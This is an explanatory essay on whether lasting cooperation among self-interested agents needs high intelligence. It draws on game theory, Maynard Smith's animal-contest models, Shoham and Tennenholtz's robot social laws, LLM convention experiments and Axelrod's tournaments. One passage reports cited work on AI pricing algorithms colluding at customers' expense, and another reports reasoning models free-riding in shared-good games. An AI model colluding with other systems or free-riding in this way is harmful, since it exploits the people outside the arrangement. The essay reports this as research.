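# Whether cooperative equilibria among autonomous agents require high intelligence

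## The question and the terms it needs

Political philosophers, economists and biologists have long studied cooperation among self-interested agents, and artificial intelligence researchers have more recently begun to study it too. In this literature, an agent is anything that acts and fares better or worse as a result, such as a person, a firm, an animal, a bacterium or a computer program. All these kinds of agents face situations in which everyone would do better if none exploited or fought the others, yet each has a reason to exploit or fight. The question is how intelligent agents must be to reach lasting cooperation in such situations. One answer is that they must be able to foresee consequences and agree on rules. The opposite answer is that very simple rules of behaviour can sustain cooperation with hardly any reasoning.

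In his 1795 essay *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant asked how to organise a state among people who are not morally good. He thought it possible "even for a race of devils, as long as they can think", so he required the ability to think but not moral goodness. The devils all want general laws for their own preservation, but each secretly means to exempt himself. The task is to find a constitution under which their selfish aims check one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no such aims.

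In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton argued that cooperation does not require thought. They argued that reciprocity, which means treating another according to how it has behaved, can evolve in bacteria. A bacterium has no brain, but it responds to the chemicals around it, some of which come from its neighbours, and it can inherit a way of responding.

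These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Kant's main claim is that intelligence is enough for cooperation, given the right institutions. Cooperation among bacteria is evidence only against the further claim that intelligence is necessary. A constitution also has to do more than a pair of microbes exchanging benefits, because it must bind a large population of intelligent agents who would all like to cheat. Comparing the two cases requires some terms from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each agent's outcome depends on what the others do.

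### Strategies, equilibria and the prisoner's dilemma

A payoff is a number that measures how well an agent does. It can stand for money, points or surviving offspring, and the agent need not know it. A strategy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation the game can produce. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. This definition doesn't require agents to reason. They can be in equilibrium because they worked it out, because they copied their neighbours, or because agents that behaved differently died out.

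The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Each of two players either cooperates, which helps the other player but lowers its own payoff, or defects. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

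If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more in both cases, and the other player is in the same position, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each player gets 1 when both could have had 3. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting earns more, so it takes very little intelligence to end up at mutual defection. Game theorists call any situation of this kind, with two or more players, a social dilemma.

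On the standard analysis, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma when two players choose separately, once, with nothing else to go on, however intelligent they are. For this reason, some critics, including the economist Ken Binmore, object that the dilemma is a poor model of the problem of cooperation. A cooperative equilibrium requires a change to the game, and the most familiar change is repetition. In a repeated game, the same agents play repeatedly and can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance after each round that another follows. If δ is 0.6, the players can expect 2.5 rounds on average.

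### The stag hunt and the problem of trust

A second game looks similar and poses a different difficulty. In the stag hunt, whose story comes from Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives it these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

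In this game, nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is hunting stag, since a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore already an equilibrium. Hunting hare separately is also an equilibrium, and it carries no risk. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and will hunt hare. Stag is the better choice only when the hunter is more than 75% sure that the partner will hunt it too. The hunters lack only trust, and they can't get it by calculating with the payoffs, because the right choice depends on what the other hunter will do.

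Trust is harder to establish in larger groups. David Hume observed that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If a hunt requires all ten hunters to keep their posts and the payoffs stay the same, each must believe that every one of the other nine is about 97% reliable.

The two games are closely related, because repetition turns the first into the second. Take the prisoner's dilemma above with δ at 0.6 and allow only two strategies. One always defects. The other, which Skyrms calls Trigger, cooperates until the other player defects and from then on defects for good. Two Trigger players earn 3 in each of an expected 2.5 rounds, which makes 7.5. A constant defector who meets Trigger earns 5 once and then 1 in each of the expected 1.5 rounds that remain. The row player's expected totals are:

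| | Other plays Trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| **Always defect** | 6.5 | 2.5 |

This is a stag hunt. Trigger and constant defection are each the best reply to themselves. Skyrms, who works through the example with slightly different payoffs, concludes that the prospect of future rounds replaces the problem of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with the problem of trust, rather than solving it. A player who looks only at the worst case will still defect.

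Biologists use a related notion for whole populations, called an evolutionarily stable strategy. Once nearly everyone in a population uses such a strategy, no rare alternative can displace it. The idea depends on which strategies leave more copies of themselves and doesn't require anyone to choose a strategy, so it applies to bacteria as well as to people.

### What counts as a cooperative equilibrium

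A cooperative equilibrium is an equilibrium that leaves every agent better off than mutual defection or fighting would. Examples are two Trigger players and two hunters waiting for a stag.

A cooperative equilibrium differs from altruism because no agent in it could raise its own payoff by ceasing to cooperate. An altruist could, since it gives up some of its own payoff to help others and gets nothing in return. Hume, whom Skyrms quotes on this point, described learning to do a service to another "without bearing him any real kindness", because he foresaw a service in return.

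Obedience to a designer is a separate case. The robots in an automated warehouse keep out of each other's way because one company wrote the rules for all of them, and none has interests of its own. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that many multi-agent systems in use early that year were tightly controlled in this way. They also warned that AI agents faithful to the people they serve can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge.

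Even a very small divergence of interests can be enough to prevent cooperation. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that supply a service together. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the lower level determines the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower level or 2 if they tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The other then does best by dropping to 5, and so on until both pick 0 and each gets 2 for a worthless service. This is the only equilibrium, although both agents care mostly about quality, and with more quality levels the bonus can be made arbitrarily small by comparison. Better reasoning doesn't help the agents here, because careful reasoning leads them both to pick 0.

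A cooperative equilibrium requires more than the absence of fighting. In the essay on the devils, which other translators call *Perpetual Peace*, Kant insists that peace among neighbours also requires more than this. He thinks a neighbour who lives under no common law is a threat simply by being near, and that one may compel him either to join a lawful order or to move away. If he moves away, the danger ends, but the two have not cooperated, and neither have animals that never meet. A cooperative equilibrium doesn't require law, as Kant's peace does, but the agents must be able to affect one another, and their strategies must make attack or cheating a losing move.

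"Better for every agent" covers only the agents in the game. Firms that keep prices high because each expects the others to punish a cut are in a cooperative equilibrium at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues call such unwanted cooperation collusion, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give pricing algorithms as a case where cooperation between AI systems should be prevented. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, add that groups can use skill at cooperating to exclude others. If very simple agents turn out to cooperate easily, that will be harmful in some markets.

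### Five things that "high intelligence" can mean

Whether cooperation needs intelligence is a question about at least five abilities, and an agent can have a lot of one and little of another. Arguments about the question often treat intelligence as a single quantity.

- **Memory** is how much of the past an agent can keep and use. Tit for tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, needs a single round of it.
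- **Computation** is how much working-out an agent can do before it acts.
- **Foresight** is how far ahead it takes consequences into account.
- **Modelling of others** is the ability to represent what another agent wants, believes or will do.
- **Learning** is the ability to change strategy in the light of results.

A greater ability to reason ahead can make cooperation harder. Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly a hundred times. In the last round, they have no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds and did not see the constant defection that this reasoning prescribes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash commented that people cannot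 be expected to reason backwards through a game of a hundred moves. Players with more foresight and computing power could have followed the argument, and two such players would have earned less.

A longer memory can also reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) measured how often language models cooperate in social dilemmas as they are given a longer record of earlier play. In one set of runs without step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with a history length of 1 and 25% of the time with a history length of 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B stayed at or near 100% throughout. The first model's results varied widely between runs at some lengths, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the effect of a longer memory evidently depends on what the rest of the system does with the record.

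The evidence on extra computation is also divided. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) cites one group that found reasoning models more responsive to incentives than ordinary chat models in reputation games, and another that found they became free riders in games about funding a shared good, leaving others to contribute. It suggests that better reasoning moves behaviour towards whatever the stated incentives reward. If so, more reasoning would help cooperation when the game rewards it and damage it otherwise.

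All five abilities are distinct from willingness to help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) isolates willingness by giving language model agents a task in which sharing information helps the others without hurting the sender. The best policy is obvious, so the difficulty of the task cannot explain why an agent withholds help. An AI system's capability, meaning its general performance on tasks, may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats others.

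Cooperation also depends partly on things outside any one agent. Dafoe and colleagues list four sources of cooperation: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding plainly depends on intelligence. But a contract that penalises cheating, or a public record of who has cheated, can support cooperation among agents that could never have invented it.

### Existence, discovery and stability

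"Can simple agents cooperate?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether a cooperative equilibrium made up of simple strategies exists. The Trigger table shows that one exists in one case, using a rule that requires remembering only whether the other player has ever defected.

Discovery is the question of whether a simple process will lead the agents to a cooperative equilibrium. Skyrms shows that a good equilibrium can exist and still be hard to reach. His example is a large population of hare hunters who meet at random, in which more successful strategies spread. Until three quarters of them hunt stag, hare hunters do better, so any small band of stag hunters dies out. A little chance variation will eventually tip the population into hunting stag, but it tips it back more readily, so over the long run the population spends nearly all its time hunting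 hare.

In Skyrms's account, a different process changes the result without requiring more intelligence. He and Robin Pemantle modeled a small group of agents that learned whom to meet simply by returning more often to partners with whom they had done well. Stag hunters came to meet other stag hunters. If agents also occasionally copied whoever was doing best, and if partnerships changed faster than strategies, the whole group slowly switched to hunting stag. When the agents instead chose the best reply to the last strategy they had met, which takes rather more thought than copying, the group split into stag hunters and hare hunters who never dealt with each other.

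Reaching an equilibrium is only part of discovering a cooperative one, because repeated games usually have many equilibria, including mutual defection. *Reasonably reasoning agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, a 2026 paper, offers a proof and experiments to show that existing AI reasoning agents can reach play close to a Nash equilibrium without special training. It leaves open whether that equilibrium is cooperative. The intelligence can also come from outside the agents. A program of a few lines may cooperate reliably because a person thought hard about how to write it, and in that case the program itself has not discovered anything.

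Cooperation is stable if it lasts despite errors, newcomers and cleverer opponents. Trigger copes badly with errors, since one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. Gradual changes in circumstances can also end cooperation suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld report a model in which news of a defection travels through a social network, so that a cheat loses the cooperation of third parties too. As conditions in the model gradually changed, the set of players who could sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from everybody to nobody. A rule that sustains cooperation among equally simple neighbours may fail against one opponent able to work out how to exploit it, so the intelligence that stability requires depends partly on who else is in the population.

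## Avoiding fights by fixed rules and conventions

Trigger and tit for tat work only between agents that meet repeatedly and remember something of their earlier encounters. Many animals compete with strangers for mates or territory and still seldom injure each other. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold back when a rival turns and exposes its side. Biologists used to explain this restraint as good for the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether it could benefit the individual animal, and defined the evolutionarily stable strategy to answer that question.

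### The hawk-dove game

The simplest model of the problem is the hawk-dove game. John Maynard Smith said in a Web of Stories interview that he invented it in Chicago while working on an idea of George Price's about retaliation, during the Vietnam War, when people were talking about hawks and doves. The 1973 paper uses a game with five strategies. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) sets out the version with two.

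Two animals meet over a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs C. A dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. Two hawks are equally likely to win the prize or be the one injured, so each expects (V − C)/2. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves each win half the time. With V at 4 and C at 10, the row player's payoffs are:

| | Other is a hawk | Other is a dove |
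|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

A rare hawk in a population of doves earns 4 while the doves earn 2, so hawks spread. When almost all are hawks, they lose 3 while a rare dove earns 0, so doves spread. The population settles at the share of hawks, p, where both earn the same on average. A hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p) and a dove earns 2(1 − p), so p is 0.4. In general, p equals V/C whenever V is less than C.

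At that point, 16% of encounters (0.4 × 0.4) are fights between two hawks, and the average payoff is 1.2. A population of only doves would average 2, but hawks could invade it. Injuries account for the whole difference of 0.8.

### Letting ownership decide

Now suppose that in every meeting one animal, the owner, reaches the prize before the other, the intruder, and that each animal is the owner half the time. Biologists call the rule "fight if owner, yield if intruder" the bourgeois strategy. If everyone follows it, nobody fights, and each animal wins half the time and earns 2 on average. An intruder that fights faces an owner that fights back, so it expects −3 instead of 0. An owner that only displays gets 2 instead of 4. The rule is a cooperative equilibrium because it prevents fights and no animal gains by breaking it.

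To follow the rule, an agent only needs to be able to tell whether it was there first and to have a different response for each case. It needs no memory of earlier meetings, no foresight and no idea of what the other animal wants.

The ownership rule can also evolve by natural selection. Against a mixture of 40% hawks and 60% doves, every strategy earns 1.2, so a rare animal that follows the rule is at no disadvantage. It earns 2 when it meets another animal that follows the rule, so the rule spreads once such animals start to meet.

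The reverse rule, "fight if intruder, yield if owner", passes the same tests. Either rule is therefore a convention, a rule that each agent gains by following if the others do. Small real differences can determine which one evolves. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed contests of endurance in which owners have more to lose than intruders. They found that a population which ignores ownership can evolve the rule that owners win, but not the reverse rule. The reverse rule is probably rare in nature, though *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* mentions a possible case among certain spiders.

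In these contests ownership acts as a signal that both animals can observe. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced a concept for such situations in 1974, the correlated equilibrium. Each agent follows a rule for choosing its move based on the signal it receives, and no agent gains by responding differently while the others keep to their rules. One agent's signal can carry information about another's. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the signals are independent.

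A traffic light is an everyday example of a correlated equilibrium. Two drivers approach a crossing, and each would like to go first, but a crash would be worse for both than waiting. The light shows green to one and red to the other. Each driver does best to obey the light as long as the other does, even if no police officer is watching, and they don't have to negotiate or guess. Some simple learning rules lead agents to correlated equilibria by trial and error.

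The ownership rule fails if the value of the prize exceeds the loss from an injury. If V rises to 12 while C stays at 10, two hawks expect 1 each, so an intruder fights because it expects to gain 1 by fighting and 0 by yielding. Fighting is now better whatever the other animal does, yet two doves would get 6 each, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. No signal can prevent the fighting, because yielding would still be worse in every case. Maynard Smith and Parker therefore expected serious fights where the loser of a territory has little chance of finding another or of surviving to breed. The bargaining theory of war also starts from the losses caused by fighting, and it deals with states that can negotiate a division of the prize.

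### Retaliation between strangers

Retaliation, which Price proposed, can limit fighting when neither animal is the owner. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, a contest was a series of moves, and at each one an animal could fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning added 60 points to an animal's score, and being seriously injured subtracted 100. The programs had memory only of the current contest.

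Five strategies competed. Hawks always fought dangerously. Mice never fought dangerously and fled from any opponent that did. Bullies attacked but backed down if the opponent fought back. Retaliators fought conventionally but hit back if attacked. Prober-retaliators did the same but occasionally tried a dangerous move, and continued if they met no resistance.

Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for each of the 15 possible pairings. Against hawks, a hawk lost 19.5 points on average while a mouse gained 19.5, so hawks could not keep other strategies out. Against retaliators, a retaliator gained 29 and a hawk lost 18.1, and no strategy did better than retaliators themselves. Like the ownership rule, this result depends on the penalties. They noted that hawks would win out if a dangerous move caused injury 90% of the time, because striking first would then decide most contests. Hawks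 would also win out if retreating unhurt lost as many points as an injury.

Later work found that retaliators were less certain to prevail. According to Maynard Smith and Parker, J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves pointed out in 1975 that a mixture of hawks and bullies is also stable. With the 1973 payoffs, that mixture is about 58% hawks and 42% bullies. Its members average about 20 points a contest, while retaliators average 29 among themselves. Which of the two states a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved.

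The other weakness comes from the mice, which also score exactly 29 against retaliators. *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* (Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues, 1981) traces the consequences of this tie. As long as nobody attacks, mice and retaliators behave alike, so the number of mice can increase by chance alone. Once there are enough mice, more aggressive strategies can invade, and the population may go through a whole cycle before retaliators return. On the 1973 figures, prober-retaliators can invade once mice exceed about 7% of the population. A stable peace among retaliators therefore requires something that maintains the willingness to retaliate even when nobody attacks.

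### Ownership among real animals

The best-known field test of the ownership rule used speckled wood butterflies. In the summer of 1976 the zoologist Nick Davies watched males defend patches of sunlight on the floor of a wood near Oxford, where they waited for females. When another male flew in, the two spiralled around each other for a few seconds and the intruder left. Davies netted owners, let other males take over their patches and then released the original owners. The new owner won every time, even after holding the patch for only a minute or two. Davies's 1978 paper was subtitled "the resident always wins", and theorists took it as evidence that animals settle disputes by an arbitrary convention.

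Later studies contradicted this reading. *Game theory in biology*, a 2023 review, describes field observations in which an owner that had left its patch for a while typically won it back from the new occupant after an aerial contest. Kemp and Wiklund, in *Residency effects in animal contests*, concluded that residency is not an arbitrary cue in this species. Davies came to agree. In an interview that Sridhar (2018) published as *Revisiting Davies 1978*, he said he had been too quick to accept the arbitrary convention as the explanation, and that ownership probably goes with some real difference in fighting ability. He now thinks the intruders gave up so easily because sunny patches were plentiful and another would soon be free, so no single patch was worth a fight.

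Hamadryas baboons provide better evidence. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment in which the primatologist Hans Kummer let a male spend 15 minutes with a female he hadn't met while a second male watched. When the second male was let in, he did not challenge the first. Kummer later swapped the males' roles and used a different female, and again the latecomer held back. A difference in strength can't explain why each male gave way to the other. However, baboons are much more capable than butterflies, so this does little to show that very simple animals follow an arbitrary rule.

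Simple animals may still settle contests using a cue that reflects a real difference between them. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, two rams can settle a dispute by horn size if both can see accurately whose horns are larger, even if horn size is a poor guide to who would win a fight. Serious fights become likely when the rams misjudge horn size, because both may then think they have the larger horns.

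Ownership can be unclear in the same way. Five times, Davies slipped a second male into an occupied patch unnoticed, and when the two males discovered each other they fought much harder than usual. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment in which Gilbert let two male swallowtail butterflies occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks. When he released both on the same day, they had a long and damaging fight. Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed pairs of birds from their territories and released them after other pairs had moved in. The contests were longer and more physical than ordinary ones between residents and intruders, and the longer the new pair had been there, the more likely it was to win.

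Suppose that in some share of hawk-dove meetings both animals believe they are the owner. With V at 4 and C at 10, once that share passes 16%, there are more fights than there would be without a convention. An animal that believes it is the owner still does best to fight until the share reaches 25%. Between 16% and 25%, then, the convention is worse than having none, but no single animal gains by abandoning it.

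### Traffic laws for robots

People who build artificial agents can choose the convention in advance and make its signals clear. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, called such rules social laws. One of their examples was a planned building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person for that person's own purposes. No single programmer could sensibly control them all, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would get little done. If every robot keeps to the right of a path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

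Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out how much a law can achieve for robots that sense very little. Their robots move on an n by n grid and collide if two enter the same cell. The first law assumes that robots can't detect each other at all. It sends them all around one fixed loop that passes through every cell. They never collide, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may have to travel nearly 10,000 steps to reach a cell next to it.

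A second law assumes that each robot can detect others one cell away. It lays a network of one-way lanes over the grid, and at junctions the robot that arrives first goes first. If the robots are few relative to the size of the grid, a trip takes about three times as many steps as it would on an empty grid. Another of their laws requires no sensing. It makes up for this by prescribing a more efficient circuit, which lets each robot reach any goal within 4n steps, or 400 on the same grid, but leaves the robots less freedom to plan their trips.

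All these guarantees assume that every robot obeys. A robot has its own reason to keep right when the others do, since driving on the left would lead to collisions. It does not always have such a reason to follow the fixed loop, because a robot that can see gaps in the traffic might gain by cutting across. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how much damage a few disobedient robots could do.

Robots that don't travel in lanes can use a rule called reciprocal collision avoidance, which Jur van den Berg, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha introduced in 2008. Each robot observes its neighbours' positions and velocities and works out which of its possible velocities would soon lead to a collision. It then makes half the change needed to avoid the collision and relies on the other robot to make the other half. If both made the full change, they would swerve apart, find the way clear, turn back and have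 to swerve again. The robots exchange no messages and don't need to know each other's destinations. The method takes more computation than a lane rule, and half the change may be too little if the other robot isn't following the same rule.

One objection is that the intelligence has only moved from the robots to whoever designs the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if it lets every agent get from any one of a set of important states to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. Such a law must be strict enough to keep agents from blocking each other but loose enough to let them reach their own goals. They proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

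The designer has to solve the problem only once, before the robots start work, which makes the result less discouraging. The result also concerns the general case, and the problem becomes manageable if, for example, the agents' states break down into a few nearly independent parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm. *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots* (Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives an algorithm that produces useful traffic laws for a broad class of grids with obstacles in arbitrary places. Still, the objection is largely correct for elaborate laws.

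### Conventions without a designer

Simpler conventions can arise among the agents themselves. In 1997 Shoham and Tennenholtz studied agents that meet at random and switch to whichever move has earned them the most in total over their recent meetings. They proved that in a class of games, which includes choosing a side of the road, this rule eventually brings the whole population to a single convention, even if no agent knows that the population exists.

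Language models can do the same. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired agents at random from a group of 24 and had each agent pick one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its own last five meetings, and its instructions did not mention a larger group. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15. The older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

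This convergence used little of the models' ability. A minimal mathematical model, in which agents only store names they have encountered and guess from them, produced much the same pattern. When Ashery and colleagues tested one of the Llama 3 versions with only two letters, agents repeated their first choice 99.4% of the time if it had matched and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. A program of a few lines could follow that rule. The task was also easy because all the agents had the same goal and no letter favoured one agent over another, whereas an ownership convention requires the intruder to accept getting nothing.

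The groups also developed preferences that their members did not have on their own. Given the letters Q and M and no history, single agents chose each about equally often, but groups settled on M more often. The preference came from how agents responded to early mismatches. After one sequence of two mismatches, an agent of the same Llama 3 version chose M 85% of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing such agents one at a time would not have shown which convention a group would adopt.

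Once a group had settled on a letter, it usually kept using it until the experimenters added agents that always used the other one. The share of such agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In earlier experiments with people, it was about 25%. Groups of one Llama 3 version that had settled on the less favoured letter switched to the other without any such agents.

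## How little memory reciprocity needs

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation, because a player's move in one round can change how the other behaves in later rounds. Conventions such as the ownership rule can't sustain cooperation when the game is played only once.

### When cooperation is an equilibrium

The folk theorem, the most general result about repeated games, shows that if a game is likely enough to continue after each round, players can sustain in equilibrium any pattern of play that gives each of them a higher average payoff than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can guarantee itself 1 a round by defecting. Constant cooperation gives each player 3, so they can sustain it in equilibrium. They can also sustain an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates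 only every second round, for averages of 1.5 and 4. The threat of defection for the rest of the game keeps the players to either pattern.

The theorem establishes whether cooperative equilibria exist, but not whether players will reach one. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, therefore think it more useful to ask how often strategies of each kind arise and how long they last. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the strategies may be, but very simple ones are enough for constant cooperation.

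A simple strategy can be described as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine its next state. Permanent retaliation, usually called grim trigger and called Trigger by Skyrms, starts in a cooperating state and switches permanently to a defecting state when the opponent first defects. Tit for tat has the same two states and the same start, but it returns to the cooperating state when the opponent cooperates. Both strategies need one bit of memory. Grim trigger stores whether the opponent has ever defected, and tit for tat stores whether the opponent defected in the last round.

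These strategies can sustain cooperation only if the probability of another round, δ, is high enough. Against grim trigger, a player that always cooperates earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player that defects earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which requires δ ≥ 1/2. The expected length of the game is then at least two rounds.

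Constant defection earns the same against tit for tat as against grim trigger. But because tit for tat resumes cooperation, a player can also defect, cooperate while tit for tat retaliates, and then defect again. This earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation earns at least as much if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3, which means at least three expected rounds. In Skyrms's example δ is 0.6, so grim trigger sustains cooperation but tit for tat does not.

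Axelrod (2000) explains in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that grim trigger makes the largest possible threat, so no other strategy can sustain cooperation under less favourable conditions. However, the threat deters only opponents that know about it, and Axelrod's tournaments showed how grim trigger fares against opponents that don't.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. The first tournament had 14 entries, mostly from academics who worked on game theory, and each match lasted 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport submitted the simplest entry, tit for tat, and it won.

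Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which he describes in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The 62 entrants could study the first tournament before they wrote their programs. Each pair played five matches of between 63 and 308 rounds. The players did not know the lengths, so they could not plan to defect in the last round. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again.

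Axelrod attributed the success of tit for tat to five traits. It is nice, meaning it never defects first. It is provocable, because it retaliates at once, and forgiving, because it resumes cooperation as soon as the opponent does. It is not envious, meaning it doesn't try to outscore its opponent. It can't, because it defects only after the opponent has, so it won both tournaments without outscoring anyone in a single match. It is also simple, so other players can work out how to cooperate with it.

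Grim trigger was also nice, but it came 7th of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, the lowest of the 39 nice programs. Some opponents defected once or twice to test how it would respond. Tit for tat punished such defections and then returned to cooperation, while grim trigger defected for the rest of the match, which led its opponents to defect too. Several entrants submitted programs that learned during play, some of them sophisticated, and none did very well. According to Axelrod, these programs mixed cooperation and defection while they gathered experience. Their opponents could not interpret the mixture and sometimes stopped cooperating, which taught the learners to defect as well.

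Axelrod ran the second tournament only once, so luck could have decided the winner. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat had the highest average score and won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31%. It played much like tit for tat, but it could break out of cycles of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checked whether the opponent was hostile or random and stopped cooperating if so. The original runner-up fell to 12th after Knight and colleagues corrected a bug in its code. Most other programs kept roughly the same rank.

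The reproduction also shows how much tit for tat's success depended on the other entrants. Programs in the second tournament cooperated 75% of the time on average, and many of their programmers had designed them to resemble tit for tat or cooperate with it, which made tit for tat hard to beat. When Knight and colleagues added one to four newer strategies to the field, in every possible combination, it still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments.

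Tit for Tat did much worse in a field of 272 strategies, most of which came from a modern software library. The best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, in 16th place. Training algorithms, not people, produced 11 of the top 15. The leading strategies cooperated with one another but exploited weaker opponents. Knight and colleagues find that the winners fit a different list of traits from Axelrod's. The new list includes being a little envious and allows for being clever.

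Even so, some of the successful strategies needed little memory. One of the trained strategies that finished ahead of Borufsen's program looks only at the previous round, and another is an automaton with four states. Their advantage over tit for tat must come largely from how well training tuned their responses. A person or some process had to do that tuning, but the finished strategies are very simple.

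### What a single error does

Programs in Axelrod's tournaments always made the move they intended. Suppose instead that a player sometimes defects by accident. If two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and player A slips in round 2, they continue as follows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player A** | cooperates | defects (slip) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
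| **Player B** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

Each now copies the other's last move, so they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 a round instead of 3. Only another slip can end the alternation, and it may lead to mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation. With occasional errors, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, though this takes longer if errors are rarer. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25, the same as two players who toss coins.

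When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with errors in 1% of moves, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat no longer won. Borufsen's program came 10th, still ahead of tit for tat. As Knight and colleagues point out, the test is a little unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had known there would be errors.

### Three ways to repair reciprocity

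**Generous tit for tat** always cooperates after the opponent has cooperated, and cooperates with probability q after the opponent has defected. If both players use it with q = 1/3, each defection has a one in three chance of going unpunished, and mutual cooperation then resumes. An accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average.

A generous player that forgives too often can be exploited. If it forgives each defection with probability q in a very long match, an opponent that always defects earns 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1 + 4q per round, which exceeds the 3 earned from mutual cooperation when q is above 1/2. An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 when it defects. When it then cooperates, it earns 3 if the generous player forgives and 0 if not, so its average is (5 + 3q)/2, which exceeds 3 when q is above 1/3.

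Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, prove that a cleverer opponent can't find anything better than these two patterns. If a player reacts only to the opponent's last move, the opponent always has a best reply that depends only on its own last move. That reply must be constant cooperation, constant defection or alternation. Generous tit for tat with a q of up to 1/3, which needs one bit of memory and a source of random numbers, can therefore sustain cooperation in a very long match, however much the opponent remembers.

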